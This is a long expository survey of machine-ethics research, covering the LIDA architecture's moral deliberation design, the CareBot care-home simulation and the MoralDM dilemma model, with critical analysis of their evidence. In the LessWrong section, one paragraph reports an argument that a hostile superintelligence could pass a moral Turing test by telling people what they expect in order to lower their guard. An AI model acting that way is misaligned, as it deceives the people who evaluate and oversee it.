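One criticism of this design is that the most persistent consideration wins, even if it is not the most important. The example gives this some support, because the rule, the facts and the arguments are the same in both columns and a single number changes the result. The objector also grows weaker each time it reaches the broadcast, although thinking about a duty not to steal more than once does not make it less binding. And the supporter restarts the timer without having to answer the objector. For example, the licence might forbid a second copy even if most of the use would be for work.

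In 2011, Wallach and colleagues addressed a version of this worry. They conceded that the process could be a "battle of urges", which some people would not count as deliberation, but replied that it does count when the competing elements correspond to reasons.

This answer is somewhat persuasive, because the arguments in the Photoshop case arise from their content. The proposal brings up the rule against stealing because the employee connects copying with theft, and an exception in the licence could come to mind in a similar way. But content mainly determines which considerations come up, and activation still determines which of them prevails. The design therefore needs activation to reflect moral importance in some way.

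Wallach and colleagues relied on feelings for this. A strong constraint, such as the one against killing, can be hard to override because experience has reinforced its links to shame or fear, giving it high activation. In the example, an employee who has learned to feel more shame about theft might have an objector that starts at 0.85 instead of 0.65. The difference between the columns would then reflect how much stealing matters to each employee.

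If an agent has learned its feelings well, this is a reasonable reply. But repetition and attention strengthen the links, so a minor rule that applies every day could come to outweigh a serious one that the agent rarely needs. A teacher could guard against this by attaching strong feelings to the serious rule from the start. Even then, the agent's conduct depends on its training. An employee who had learned about software from colleagues who copied it freely would probably have a weak objector and would deliberate in much the same way before copying the program. The designers accepted that an agent would need long experience before it weighed considerations well, and compared this to teaching a young adult to be considerate.

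Metacognitive supervision could answer the objection more directly. A process that monitored the deliberation might detect that the rule against stealing had lost only because its activation had faded, or that no supporter had answered it. The process that Wallach and colleagues described, however, would simply end a deliberation that had lasted too long, and they did not say what standard it would use to choose between the alternatives.

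The objection matters less for LIDA as a theory of how people think. People sometimes give in to temptation because they are tired of arguing with themselves, and a psychological model should probably allow for that. Someone building a robot carer has more reason to worry, since a patient's refusal of treatment should not count for less because the robot has already considered it several times.

### How a rule becomes automatic

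LIDA can learn from a rule every time the rule reaches the broadcast. If the rule against stealing recurs in similar situations, perceptual memory may form a new node for a narrower rule, such as one against copying software without a licence. With further use, this node gains links to other nodes, especially to negative feelings.

Eventually the node becomes active as soon as the agent perceives a situation that might tempt it to copy software. The node enters the workspace with the rest of the percept and inhibits the proposer codelets that would suggest copying. So an employee who has learned the rule thoroughly no longer needs to argue against copying the program, because the idea does not come up.

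This lets LIDA turn a slow, explicit rule into a fast one. It also avoids the problem with persistence, because without a proposal there is no timer and no contest for a supporter to win. But the agent may find it harder to notice exceptions. If the company bought a licence that allowed home use, an employee with a strong automatic rule might never consider installing the program at home unless new information reached attention and started a deliberation.

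Permissions can also become automatic. One deliberation may be enough for the agent to begin learning a scheme, so a poor decision can start a habit. Whether the habit strengthens depends on what the agent learns from the results.

### Imagining what would happen

An agent may need to work out the results of several actions before it chooses one. Wallach and colleagues give the example of an architect designing a house for a wooded plot who wants to save as many trees as possible. The architect has learned sequences of internal actions for placing rooms on an imagined floor plan, and other sequences for judging the plan by functional, aesthetic and moral standards. Proposers, objectors and supporters then help choose between the finished plans.

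All this takes many cycles. The plans exist mainly as structures in the workspace, which LIDA builds from the same nodes and links it uses to represent the actual situation, though the architect can also put some of the work on paper. The evaluation is finished before anyone cuts down a tree.

In their 2011 paper, Wallach and colleagues described how such a plan could improve in small steps. Once the agent has built a scenario and proposed to act on it, the proposal may bring objections to mind. The next action can be as simple as changing one part of the scenario. For instance, if the kitchen would stand where an old oak grows, the architect might move the kitchen and test the plan again.

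This makes imagination an extension of ordinary deliberation, but the architect's problem is fairly easy because the trees stay where they are and the architect can count how many each plan would save. By contrast, a robot carer deciding how to tell a patient bad news would have to imagine what the patient already suspected and how he might react. Wallach and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know whether LIDA's method could be scaled up to build and evaluate complex scenarios.

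### Learning from the result

When LIDA selects an action, it also creates an expectation codelet, which is an attention codelet that looks for information about the result. The codelet becomes strongly active if the result differs from what the agent predicted. Once the difference reaches attention, procedural learning makes the agent more or less likely to repeat the action in similar situations.

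LIDA monitors all its actions this way, whether or not they involve moral questions. Wallach and colleagues thought this monitoring could contribute to moral development when an agent had considered moral factors in making its choice and expected a good moral result. This condition matters because if the employee expected only that Photoshop would run on the computer at home, and it does, the result matches the prediction and copying becomes more likely next time. If the employee had expected the company to approve and the manager objects, the employee could learn a different lesson.

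The agent can learn only from results that it notices. Nobody may ever discover the copied program, and the employee may never see any harm to the company that makes it. The expectation codelet would then have little to correct, and the agent would have to rely mostly on the rule against stealing, applied before it acts.

### The limits that the designers acknowledged

Wallach and colleagues called the LIDA model "morally neutral". Like a person, a LIDA agent could act on a strong impulse without considering anyone else's needs. The model included a way for agents to learn, which the researchers hoped would be a step towards a fuller account of moral education.

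LIDA also had no theory of mind, which is the ability to represent what other people believe and intend. One of the group's earlier papers had suggested that existing modules might be enough to build one, but nobody had yet done so. This is a serious gap for a moral agent. The robot carer might recognise fear in a patient's face but be unable to work out that the patient had mistaken a routine injection for an operation.

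The three authors wondered whether proposers and objectors were too simple to capture conflicts between moral rules. They also asked whether anyone could understand morality without a full account of its social side, and how well LIDA would handle delicate negotiations between agents with competing interests. They had ideas for meeting some of these challenges, but described those ideas as theories with no proof of concept.

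They were more hopeful that a future agent inspired by LIDA might consider more proposals, objections and evidence than a person can, and so perhaps choose better than many people do. The larger number would help only if the important considerations had enough activation to reach attention before the timer ran out.

### The claim about consciousness

In their 2011 paper, Wallach and colleagues used the design to argue that consciousness plays a functional role in most, and perhaps all, moral decisions. The claim is less surprising than it may seem, because they use "conscious" in its LIDA sense and the broadcast supplies the information for almost every choice the architecture makes.

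They accepted that a machine without consciousness could make many moral decisions by applying rules to the information it had, but argued that consciousness becomes more important in complex surroundings. There an agent has to recognise that a situation is morally significant, separate essential information from the rest, decide whether it knows enough and judge what others intend, all in the time available. A global broadcast is one way to combine the results of these processes.

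Wallach and colleagues also drew on his 2005 hypothesis that consciousness and moral decision making evolved together. For example, an animal may see a predator in the distance without feeling an immediate urge to fight or flee. If it keeps paying attention, it may learn that a predator that has just eaten is not dangerous. It can then go back to feeding its young and check on the predator from time to time. Wallach and colleagues regarded this as a moral decision in the sense that the animal has to assign values to uncertain information.

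The example reasonably supports the idea that sustained attention helps in ambiguous situations. Its support for a link between attention and morality is weaker, because the animal may be thinking only of its own safety. The presence of young might make the animal's choice moral under the authors' definition, which requires consideration for others, but the argument does not depend on the young.

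Wallach and colleagues also proposed that an agent should be called fully conscious only if it can make moral decisions, though they admitted that they had not argued for this directly. The proposal goes well beyond the claim about the broadcast.

Wallach and colleagues contrasted their position with the "organic" view that Steve Torrance had defended in 2008. Torrance held that only biological organisms can be sentient, and that a humanoid robot without sentience would lack the empathy that moral agency requires. Wallach and colleagues took this view seriously but replied that not every moral problem calls for empathy. An agent can probably decide whether to copy Photoshop without it. Torrance's argument is harder to dismiss for a robot comforting a grieving patient. If he is right, they wrote, silicon agents will never get beyond "deductive empathy", in which they work out what other people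 feel but cannot share it.

### The response on LessWrong

LessWrong is an online forum for discussing rationality and the dangers of advanced AI. A post there titled *Wallach, Franklin, & Allen, "A Conceptual and Computational Model"* reproduced the abstract of the 2010 paper and suggested that it would interest many readers. It received two comments, both about finding related literature, and neither objected to LIDA. One quoted a passage that described writing safeguards like Asimov's laws into a program's source code as a "bottom-up" strategy. Allen and his colleagues would have called this top-down, so the field's main terms did not have a settled meaning outside it.

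Readers raised objections to the field as a whole in a separate discussion, *A brief overview of machine ethics*. One commenter was concerned with Friendly AI, the project of ensuring that a future machine far more intelligent than people would not turn against them. The commenter argued that almost all researchers were either working on a different problem, such as how to stop near-future robots from killing the wrong people, or thinking about Friendly AI without making useful progress. The commenter added that the Singularity Institute, an organisation devoted to Friendly AI, had largely failed to make useful progress as well.

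A reader of several papers in the field argued more specifically that a hostile superintelligence could pass the moral Turing test by giving the answers people expected, if this made them less wary. The reader also doubted that a machine could apply Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. A police officer who locks up a bank robber is presumably acting on a principle that other officers could follow, but a machine might generalise the action to everyone locking up everyone else. The machine must already describe the action in the right terms to get the right answer.

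LIDA has a similar difficulty with the rule against stealing, which the agent recalls only if it already connects copying with theft. The complaint about Friendly AI applies to LIDA in a different way. Wallach and colleagues wanted a practical method for agents that have to act with limited time and information, and they did not claim to have made a superintelligent machine safe. A far more capable agent with the same architecture would still act on whatever feelings and rules its training had made strongest. That limitation is not a reason to reject the design for a robot carer, whose builders would have the more immediate problem of getting it to notice a frightened patient.

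## CareBot and what had been built in LIDA by 2015

By 2015, a working LIDA program called CareBot could do a small part of a robot carer's job: fetching food, drinks and medicine for patients in a simulated care home. Madl and Franklin (2015) described it in *Constrained Incrementalist Moral Decision Making for a Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architecture*, a chapter of Robert Trappl's book *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems*. The chapter is in the book's "Implementations" section, but most of the moral reasoning it describes was planned and not yet implemented.

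Tamas Madl and Franklin proposed something more limited than the 2010 design. They would restrict a robot to one job and program only the moral decisions that job requires. They wrote that people have reached no consensus on ethics, and that ethical theories made for humans are often too vague to turn into code. To their knowledge, no existing artificial moral agent came close to passing a full moral Turing test. But manufacturers had sold about three million service robots in 2012, 20% more than the year before, and Madl and Franklin thought machines that could cause harm needed some solution soon.

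### Four levels of constraint

Madl and Franklin used Care-O-Bot as their example, a real home-assistance robot with a movable arm, walking supports, two cameras and a laser scanner. Its developers had shown it fetching and carrying objects, and in principle it could also set a table, call a doctor or help someone stand up. Each ability gives the robot new ways to do harm. Madl and Franklin suggested limiting these harms at Sloman's three levels of control and at a lower level they called noncognitive.

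At the noncognitive level, engineers limit what the robot's body can do. One team had designed a personal robot with so little force, speed and range of movement that it should not be able to injure anyone. This kind of limit works whatever the robot decides to do. But a weak, slow robot can still hand a patient the wrong medicine, and it cannot lift a patient who has fallen.

At the reactive level, designers can leave dangerous actions out of the robot's repertoire. For example, the arm command might allow only a small movement, so no single action could produce a full swing. A negative feeling can also inhibit an action while the robot is running. The designers would need to supply only the feelings relevant to the robot's job.

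Feelings can also prompt actions. In one example, a feature detector picks up the quick, uncontrolled downward movement of someone falling and sends activation to a "concern" node. A cry for help activates the same node. Once the node is active enough to reach the broadcast, the robot calls for emergency help, all within a single cognitive cycle.

The deliberative level adds explicit rules, which the robot would recall as in the 2010 design. In a dilemma, the robot could simulate several courses of action and choose the one that best fit all its rules. Madl and Franklin thought that rules for one job would be much easier to write than rules that captured a whole ethical theory.

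They also considered a utilitarian agent, which would have to simulate each action, estimate how much positive feeling it would produce in everyone involved, and compare the results. Because this takes so much computation, they proposed limiting how many people the simulation could include and how long it could run. The robot would fall back on its quick reactions beyond those limits. This would stop it from freezing, but it would also mean less thought for the decisions that affect the most people.

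At the metacognitive level, a robot could examine its own rules. It might test them against something like Kant's categorical imperative by simulating how each rule would work in different situations. This was judged intractable with the computers and cognitive models of the time.

### Adding rules step by step, with moral tests

Madl and Franklin did not expect designers to get all the rules right at the start, so they adopted adaptive incrementalism, an approach Thomas Powers had proposed in 2011. The designer begins with a few rules or constraints, tests the robot, and then adds, changes or removes rules as problems appear.

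They combined this with test-driven development, in which programmers write the test for a feature before the feature itself. After every change, they rerun all the earlier tests to check whether they have broken anything. Studies of ordinary software had linked the method to fewer defects and more reliable programs.

A moral test would simulate a situation and specify which outcomes are acceptable. In one example, the robot detects a person falling. It should call for help immediately, check for vital signs and injuries, and call an ambulance if necessary. Suppose the developers later add an action that sends the robot to recharge when its battery is low. If the robot then heads for the charger during the falling test, the test fails, and the developers know they have to restrict the new action.

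Tests are a good way to catch such mistakes, because someone programming a battery routine may not be thinking about falls. But they can catch only failures somebody has anticipated. If nobody has written a test in which a patient chokes silently, the robot could pass every test and still go to recharge while a patient chokes.

Madl and Franklin suggested deriving tests from legal cases and from UNESCO's casebooks for teaching bioethics, which cover subjects such as human dignity and the balance of benefit and harm. Peter Asaro had argued that legal requirements would probably be the first constraints on robots, and that the legal system offers a practical way to think about responsibility before people agree on a moral framework.

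Turning a case into a test would take a lot of work. Readers of a written case usually learn that a patient refused treatment and whether the patient was competent to refuse. In a realistic simulation, the robot would have to work out both itself.

They also proposed running the tests while the robot was in service, with a mechanism to switch it off if it failed one. This makes sense because a LIDA agent learns, and one that passed every test before delivery might later pick up a bad habit. But a robot that shuts down while helping a patient stand may let the patient fall, so the decision to shut down would also need a moral test.

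### The simulated care home

CareBot's world is a simple two-dimensional map with elderly or disabled patients, a kitchen, a medicine cabinet, a toilet and a power outlet. The robot's main goal is to keep the patients healthy and help them with daily activities, while recharging when necessary and avoiding obstacles. It can fetch things, and it can also recognise when a patient has no vital signs and alert a caregiver.

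The program used two of the four levels of constraint. Its designers limited CareBot's speed and allowed it only to carry light objects and communicate with people. They also chose its perceptual nodes and action schemes to suit the care home. They had not yet implemented explicit rules at the deliberative level, and LIDA's software framework did not support metacognition.

Madl and Franklin explained one decision in detail. CareBot is next to patient 2, carrying that patient's food, when patient 3 calls out.

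CareBot copies information about the scene from the simulation, so it does not have to interpret a camera image or understand speech. Simple detectors activate nodes for patient 2, the food, patient 3's call and CareBot's full battery. These nodes enter the workspace, which also contains the goal of feeding patient 2 and the fact that patient 2 is within reach. Long-term memory can add relevant facts, such as which medicines a patient needs.

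Attention codelets then form two coalitions. One contains patient 2, the robot's position beside the patient and the goal of delivering the food. The other contains the call and its source, patient 3. The first coalition wins the broadcast. The scheme for handing over the food fits both the broadcast and the robot's goal, so CareBot gives patient 2 the food while patient 3 waits.

If patient 3 had a medical emergency, an emergency detector would give the call much higher activation. The second coalition would then win, and CareBot would attend to patient 3.

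This order of priorities is sensible, and it needs only the mechanisms LIDA uses for any other choice. To that extent, CareBot supports Wallach and colleagues' claim for general machinery. But the designers supplied the priorities when they chose the robot's goals and detectors. CareBot has no rule about whom to help first, and a frightened patient whose call did not register as an emergency would wait like anyone else.

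The evidence that the program makes this choice is also less direct than it could be. Madl and Franklin explained how LIDA should reach the decision, writing that there would "presumably" be at least two coalitions and that the first would "presumably" win. They stated that LIDA agents had implemented single-cycle decisions like this one. Although CareBot has a logging panel, they gave no activation values from a run for the two coalitions.

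### The diabetic patient's dessert

To show how the robot might prevent harm, Madl and Franklin changed the example so that Patient 2 is diabetic and has asked for a very sugary dessert. They wrote that CareBot would need additional knowledge, programmed in advance, before it could safely fetch food for diabetic patients. The rest of the example describes what a robot with that knowledge would do.

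The simpler solution uses feelings. Detectors for high-sugar food would activate the "concern" node. The designers would also have to add schemes for situations that raise concern, such as one for contacting a person. CareBot would then alert a caregiver or doctor instead of handing over the dessert. The caregiver might explain the danger to the patient or suggest something else to eat.

This reaction would be easy to add to the simulation, where a program can label each food with its sugar content, but harder to get right in a real care home. If sugar alone activated the node, the robot would call a doctor whenever any patient wanted dessert. Connecting the node to the patient's diagnosis as well would help, but a diabetic patient whose blood sugar has dropped too low needs sugar quickly, and the reaction would delay that treatment.

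Madl and Franklin proposed that if the robot could not reach anyone, it should deliberate using the proposers and objectors from the 2010 design. It could respect the patient's autonomy by handing over the dessert, or protect the patient's health by asking them to wait until a person arrived to decide. To compare these options, it would have to simulate the results of each in a part of the workspace called the "virtual window", which would require information about how sugar affects people with diabetes.

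LIDA could not do this in 2015. Deliberation had run in IDA, but nobody had yet implemented it in LIDA, and LIDA's internal actions and virtual window were not developed enough to support the comparison. Copying IDA's procedure for job offers would not have given CareBot a way to represent a patient's autonomy.

Even with these parts in place, someone would have to decide how much autonomy should count. In the 2010 design, this would depend on activation. If the designers gave "concern" a very high activation, the robot might never let a diabetic patient have dessert, but if they gave it too little, the robot would do whatever patients asked. A moral test for this case would have required Madl and Franklin to say which option the robot should choose, and they did not.

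### What the group measured

Madl and Franklin reported no success rate for CareBot, no comparison with another program or a human carer, and no results from any moral test. Their chapter shows that CareBot could make single-cycle decisions in a simulated care home, but readers cannot judge from it how reliably CareBot looked after its patients.

Franklin's group published measurements for other LIDA agents. In the LIDA tutorial, Franklin and colleagues described one that reproduced the attentional blink, in which people watching a rapid stream of digits for two letters often miss the second if it comes soon after the first with a digit in between. The agent was built on the assumption that attention uses up a resource that takes about 400 milliseconds to recover, and it made the same mistake.

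Another agent pressed a button when a light turned green, and its cognitive cycle averaged 283 milliseconds. That figure is weaker evidence for the model because the designers had set the length of each phase to match findings from neuroscience.

In these studies, the group could compare its agents with data psychologists had already collected, but CareBot had no such benchmark. A set of moral tests could have provided one, and the chapter had explained how to write such tests.

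### LIDA's moral parts in 2010 and 2015

Papers on LIDA often describe its design and its working code together. In 2014 Franklin and colleagues introduced separate labels for the two, and gave feelings as an example of something that existed only in the design. The distinction was needed because, for example, Wallach and colleagues had written in 2010 that LIDA "implements" alarms, but no LIDA program had them even in 2015.

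The most detailed record of what had been built comes from the tutorial, which cites the CareBot chapter. In it, Franklin and colleagues classed each part of LIDA as fully, partly or not yet implemented, separately for the general framework and for individual agents. The distinction matters because a mechanism that exists only in one agent is not ready for others to use. The table below combines their classification with the accounts by Madl and Franklin and, for 2010, by Wallach and colleagues.

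| Part of LIDA | Status in 2010 | Status in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action in a single cycle | Designed; extent of working code not stated | Implemented, and used in CareBot |
| Feelings and emotions as motives | Designed | Not implemented |
| Alarms | Designed | Not implemented |
| Moral rules in declarative memory | Designed | Memory implemented, but no moral rules added to CareBot |
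| Deliberation with proposers and objectors | Designed for LIDA | Not implemented in LIDA |
| Imagining the results of actions | Designed in outline | Not developed enough to compare options |
| Attention to morally relevant facts | Codelets still to be designed | General attention codelets partly implemented |
| Perceptual, episodic and procedural learning | Designed; code at various stages | Partly implemented |
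| Attentional learning | Not yet designed | Working in one experimental agent |
| Theory of mind | Proposed | Designed; no working version reported |
| Metacognition | Postponed | Not supported by the framework |
| Moral decision making as a whole | Designed | Partly implemented in an agent, absent from the framework |

The last row could be misleading if read without the others. Franklin and colleagues credited an agent with partial moral decision making and cited the CareBot chapter, but they also recorded that no LIDA agent had working emotions, alarms or deliberation. That left only a single-cycle choice by a robot with limited abilities. They described other agents individually, but not CareBot.

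The absence of emotions matters especially because the 2010 design relied on them for an agent's values. CareBot could work without them because its designers gave it goals directly. It therefore offers no evidence that learned feelings would make an agent's choices more moral.

Attentional learning was the clearest advance. By 2012 the group had built an agent that learned what to attend to. They tested it on a task in which a coloured cue appeared briefly on one side of a screen, followed by a black target on the same side or the other. The agent responded in 360 milliseconds on average when the cue and target were on the same side and in 380 when they were on opposite sides, much like the people in the original experiment.

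The agent learns from whatever wins its attention. If an existing attention codelet brought the item to attention, that codelet becomes stronger. If a built-in default codelet brought in something new, the agent creates a specialised codelet to look for it in future. A robot carer could in principle learn to watch for a patient's distress this way, but something else about the distress, such as its loudness, would have to attract the robot's attention first, so the robot might never get the chance to learn from a patient who suffered quietly.

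Deliberation was much less developed. Franklin and colleagues acknowledged that much of their earlier work concerned processes that fit within a single cycle. They were developing a program called Medical Agent X, which would have to reason over many cycles to rank possible diagnoses and plan how to rule them in or out. They wrote that this project was beginning to make them think about deliberative problem solving.

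They also described a practical obstacle to using rules. LIDA stored most knowledge as networks of nodes and links, and comparing two networks could take a lot of computation. An agent has to make such comparisons constantly, for example to recognise that its situation resembles one that a moral rule covers. The group was working on representing knowledge instead as long lists of numbers, which are easier to compare and to combine with neural networks.

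### Later work on the missing parts

Sean Kugele made the largest later addition to LIDA's working code that bears on moral deliberation. His doctoral dissertation at the University of Memphis was *Embodied, Simulation-Based Cognition* (2023). Franklin, who had been his adviser, died that year. Kugele implemented new versions of perception, action selection and procedural learning, and added a form of mental imagery that lets an agent work with simulated objects as well as ones it perceives.

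Kugele tested learning with a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several gambling machines and must discover which is best. He tested imagery with a mental rotation task, a standard experiment in which people compare two shapes at different angles by mentally turning one. The agent worked with simple figures made of joined squares.

This supplied part of what CareBot lacked, since an agent that can imagine a change before making it has a basis for comparing actions. The dessert case would require much more, because a robot would have to imagine how sugar might affect a patient over several hours and how the patient would feel about being refused. Kugele said his implementation focused on three areas, which did not include moral rules or the contest between proposers and objectors.

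Researchers also continued to think about how an agent ends a deliberation. *Modeling Long-Term Intentions and Narratives* links this to self-narratives, the stories in which agents arrange important events in their lives into causes and effects. Without the support of these stories, many deliberate decisions would end in "stifled indecision". A robot carer that thought of itself as someone who respects patients' wishes might settle the dessert question on that basis, which would be a better reason than its timer running out.

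As of October 2026, no LIDA agent is known to have recalled a moral rule, weighed it against a competing consideration and acted on the result.

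## Models tested against human moral judgments: MoralDM, ICARUS and CLARION, from 2008

While the LIDA group was designing a complete agent, other researchers chose a smaller problem that they could test. They gave programs moral dilemmas that psychologists had already put to people, and checked whether the programs chose what most people had chosen. The best documented of these programs is MoralDM, from Northwestern University. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) presented it as a model of human moral decisions. MoralDM ran as code from the start, and its designers published scores for the whole program and for its main parts.

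### Where people depart from cost-benefit reasoning

One of the dilemmas comes from a 1999 study by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron. During a famine, a convoy of food trucks is on its way to a refugee camp. You can order it to go to a second, larger camp instead. The order would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Anyone who only wanted to minimise deaths would give the order, but the participants tended not to.

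Psychologists explain such answers by protected (or sacred) values, such as human life, which people refuse to trade for anything else. Someone deciding about a protected value pays less attention to quantities and more to their own actions. They may therefore prefer to do nothing even when this leads to a worse result.

People's moral judgments also depend on how an action causes harm. For *MoralDM*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) used an example from Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich in which a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. Someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest, or throw one guest onto the bomb. Either action would kill one guest, but participants were more likely to choose throwing the bomb. Throwing the bomb acts on the source of the harm (agent intervention), while throwing the guest acts on a potential victim (patient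 intervention).

MoralDM had to reproduce both effects. It had one mode that compared harms and benefits, another that followed rules about protected values, and a way to choose between them.

### Turning a dilemma into logic

Researchers who model human thought often write the logical description of each problem by hand. They may, perhaps without noticing, describe a problem in whatever way makes the program succeed. Dehghani and colleagues called this danger tailorability, so they used a separate language-understanding program, EA NLU, to do most of the translation into logic.

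EA NLU could not process ordinary English, so a person first rewrote each dilemma in short, simple sentences. The convoy dilemma became four sentences, which stated outright that the order would cause 100 people to die. When a word or phrase had several possible meanings, the program displayed them and a person picked the right one.

From the four sentences, EA NLU identified the convoy, the order, the two groups of people and the size of each group. It linked the order to the rescue of one group and the deaths of the other. Because the text mentioned "you" and presented the order as only a possibility, the program inferred that someone had to choose between giving the order and doing nothing.

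This reduced tailoring but did not remove it, because the person who rewrites the dilemma still decides which facts to keep and which causes to state. For example, the simplified version leaves out the original's statement that airplanes cannot be used. In the largest test, eight of the twelve dilemmas were too difficult for EA NLU, so the researchers encoded them by hand.

### Protected values and the comparison of quantities

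MoralDM used about 1.2 million facts from ResearchCyc, a large collection of everyday knowledge. The designers added facts about protected values, including one that covered the death of a person. A rule checked whether any choice had a consequence involving a protected value. In the convoy dilemma both choices do, because people die either way.

The program then gave each choice a utility, a number that measures how good its results are. Giving the order saves 1,000 people and kills 100, so its utility is 900. Doing nothing saves the 100 but lets the 1,000 die, so its utility is −900.

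To model people's reduced attention to quantities, the designers adapted a method for comparing numbers roughly. Two utilities, *A* and *B*, count as close if:

|*A* − *B*| ≤ *k* × max(|*A*|, |*B*|)

Otherwise they count as distant. A third relation, "greater than", lies between the two and holds when |*A*| ≤ *k*|*B*|. The parameter *k* runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value makes the program less sensitive to quantity. For example, 100 and 1,000 differ by 900. If *k* is 0.5, the largest difference that counts as close is 500, so the numbers are distant. If *k* is 0.95, the limit is 950, so they are close.

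MoralDM starts from *k* = 1 − |*a*|/|*b*|, where *a* and *b* are the utilities of the two choices. It then adjusts *k* by an amount ε, which is *k*/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below one half and (1 − *k*)/*k* otherwise. It adds ε if the dilemma involves a protected value and subtracts it if not. The result determines how the program decides:

| Protected value? | Utilities | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Choose the highest utility |
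| Yes | An order of magnitude apart | Choose the highest utility |
| Yes | Not an order of magnitude apart | Follow the rule about the protected value |

Dehghani and colleagues reported that, in the convoy scenario, *k* starts at 0 and ε equals 1. Because a protected value is involved, *k* rises to 1, so the program treats the utilities as close and does nothing. Without a protected value, *k* would stay at 0, and the program would treat the utilities as distant and redirect the convoy.

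These figures do not follow from the printed formulas. When *k* is 0, the formula for ε also gives 0. And since 900 and −900 differ by 1,800, they cannot count as close for any *k* up to 1. Dehghani's doctoral dissertation, *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making* (2009), repeats the same formulas and figures. The program may have used a different calculation and still given the reported answers, but readers cannot reproduce the decisive step from the publications.

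The method itself also has a problem, because the starting value of *k* depends only on the ratio between the two utilities. In a dilemma like this one, doing nothing reverses the results of acting, so the ratio is always 1. If the order would save a million people and kill one, *k* would still start at 0, and the program would presumably leave the million to die. The second row of the table seems intended to prevent this, but the numbers alone would never make it apply.

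The program also adjusts *k* for the way an action causes harm, but the published accounts conflict on the direction of the adjustment. In 2008 the designers wrote that MoralDM was less sensitive to quantity when an action affected the source of the harm, as in throwing the bomb. In Dehghani's dissertation, it was more sensitive in that case. The dissertation version fits the human answers better, because people were more willing to sacrifice one guest for nine by throwing the bomb.

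### Rules and earlier cases

Two modules then worked on the dilemma in parallel. The first-principles module applied the rules in the table. Its designers described the rule for protected values as selecting the choice that violates none of them, which gives no answer when people die either way. The rule that Dehghani printed for the convoy gives one by requiring that the choice be an inaction. So the designers wrote the preference for inaction into the program, based on the psychological findings, and it did not emerge from the program's reasoning.

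The analogy module compared the new dilemma with dilemmas the program had already solved. It used the Structure-Mapping Engine, which is based on Dedre Gentner's theory that people draw analogies by matching relations between things more than the things themselves. For example, another of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas concerns a road-safety programme that saves 50 lives a year in one area. Moving its funds elsewhere would save 200 lives but lose those 50. This dilemma is about roads rather than refugee camps, but it has the same structure, in which an action saves a larger group and causes deaths in a smaller one.

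The engine matches the convoy to the funds and the two camps to the two areas. The solved case also contains a decision to leave the funds where they are. The convoy dilemma has no matching decision yet, so the engine carries this one over as a suggestion to leave the convoy on its present course.

MoralDM accepted such a suggestion only if the two cases were similar enough and had the same relation between their utilities. Each acceptable case counted as one vote, and the program picked the choice with the most votes. Dehghani set the similarity threshold at 0.45 after trying several values on four of the dilemmas he also used to test the program, so the analogy module's scores may be slightly inflated.

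If only one module found an answer, MoralDM used it. If they disagreed, the 2008 version followed the rules, while the later version followed the analogy when the earlier case was a very close match. MoralDM defined how its parts interact more clearly than most hybrids of the period, although the interaction is limited. Each module finishes its work before the program chooses between the results, whereas in LIDA's design a rule can trigger an objection while the agent is still considering what to do.

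### How often MoralDM agreed with people

The designers counted an answer as correct if it matched the choice of most participants in the original study. Their two papers of 2008 reported the following numbers of correct answers:

| Dilemmas | Whole program | Rules alone | Analogy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 from Waldmann and Dieterich | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 from Ritov and Baron | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| 8 drawn from both studies | 8 | 8 | 5 |

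The last set overlaps with the other two, so the program matched the majority on 15 of 16 different dilemmas. The rules alone would have matched it on 12 of the 16, and analogy alone on 14.

The two modules failed for different reasons. The rules failed on a dilemma about Israeli settlements because nobody had entered the fact that some Israelis treat land as a protected value. The analogy module found the right answer by comparing the land with a nature preserve in another case. On the set of eight dilemmas, the analogy module failed on the first because it had no earlier cases to use, and on two others because their causal structure was too unusual. In one, a torpedo is about to kill six soldiers, and destroying it would kill three others.

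Dehghani and colleagues concluded that MoralDM needed both modules, but their evidence is modest. Within each set of dilemmas, one module alone did as well as the whole program. Combining them helped because that module was not the same in every set, and across the 16 dilemmas the combination got one more answer right than analogy alone.

A more serious problem is that most of the dilemmas had the same answer. When Joseph Blass and Forbus later chose cases to test an improved version, they kept only eight, because the right answer in the others was always "do nothing" and a program could do well by chance. By that description, a program that ignored the text and always did nothing would have matched the majority on all twelve of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas, one more than MoralDM. The designers reported that eight correct answers out of eight was statistically significant (*p* < 0.005). That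 is about the chance of getting all eight right by tossing a coin (1 in 256), which is a weak baseline for a program with a built-in preference for inaction.

The third experiment tested whether the analogy module improved with experience. The researchers built every possible library of one to seven cases from the eight solved dilemmas and tested the module on the dilemmas left out. As the library grew, the module answered more dilemmas correctly and left fewer unanswered. Its share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but this change was not statistically significant.

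In the first experiment, the researchers stored only the correct decisions in the library. A robot that had to rely on its own decisions would also store its mistakes, and could repeat them by analogy.

### The same dilemmas in Iran

Dehghani gave four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas to 270 university and final-year school students in Iran. Besides the convoy dilemma, the students considered whether to save some species of fish by letting others go extinct, whether to exchange an old-growth forest for a larger piece of similar land, and whether to move financial aid from one factory to a bigger one.

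| Dilemma | Participants with a protected value | What most of them chose |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy | 67% | Act (79%) |
| Fish | 42% | Act (81%) |
| Forest | 29% | Do nothing (89%) |
| Factory aid | 23% | Do nothing (85%) |

MoralDM's rules predict that people with a protected value will do nothing in all four cases. The predictions were wrong for the convoy and the fish. Many participants said it was justified to sacrifice a smaller group of lives to save a larger one. Dehghani did not regard this as ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, because these people still held the lives sacred. He connected their answers to the importance of sacrifice in Iranian culture and added rules for a third, "sacrificial" decision mode.

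He could do this without changing the program's architecture. He presented that as an advantage, and it is one, because a model of moral judgment should be able to represent people who disagree. But rules written to fit a set of answers will fit them. To test whether the sacrificial mode describes how Iranians think, someone would have to use it to predict their answers to dilemmas that weren't used to design it.

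Dehghani also thought that people learn some of their morality from the stories of their culture. He ran experiments with Iranian and American participants on how people apply well-known Iranian stories to new situations, then simulated the results by giving MoralDM the stories as earlier cases. This is a more interesting way to model a culture than adding a rule, because the program has to find the relevant story and infer what follows from it.

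### Learning from groups of cases

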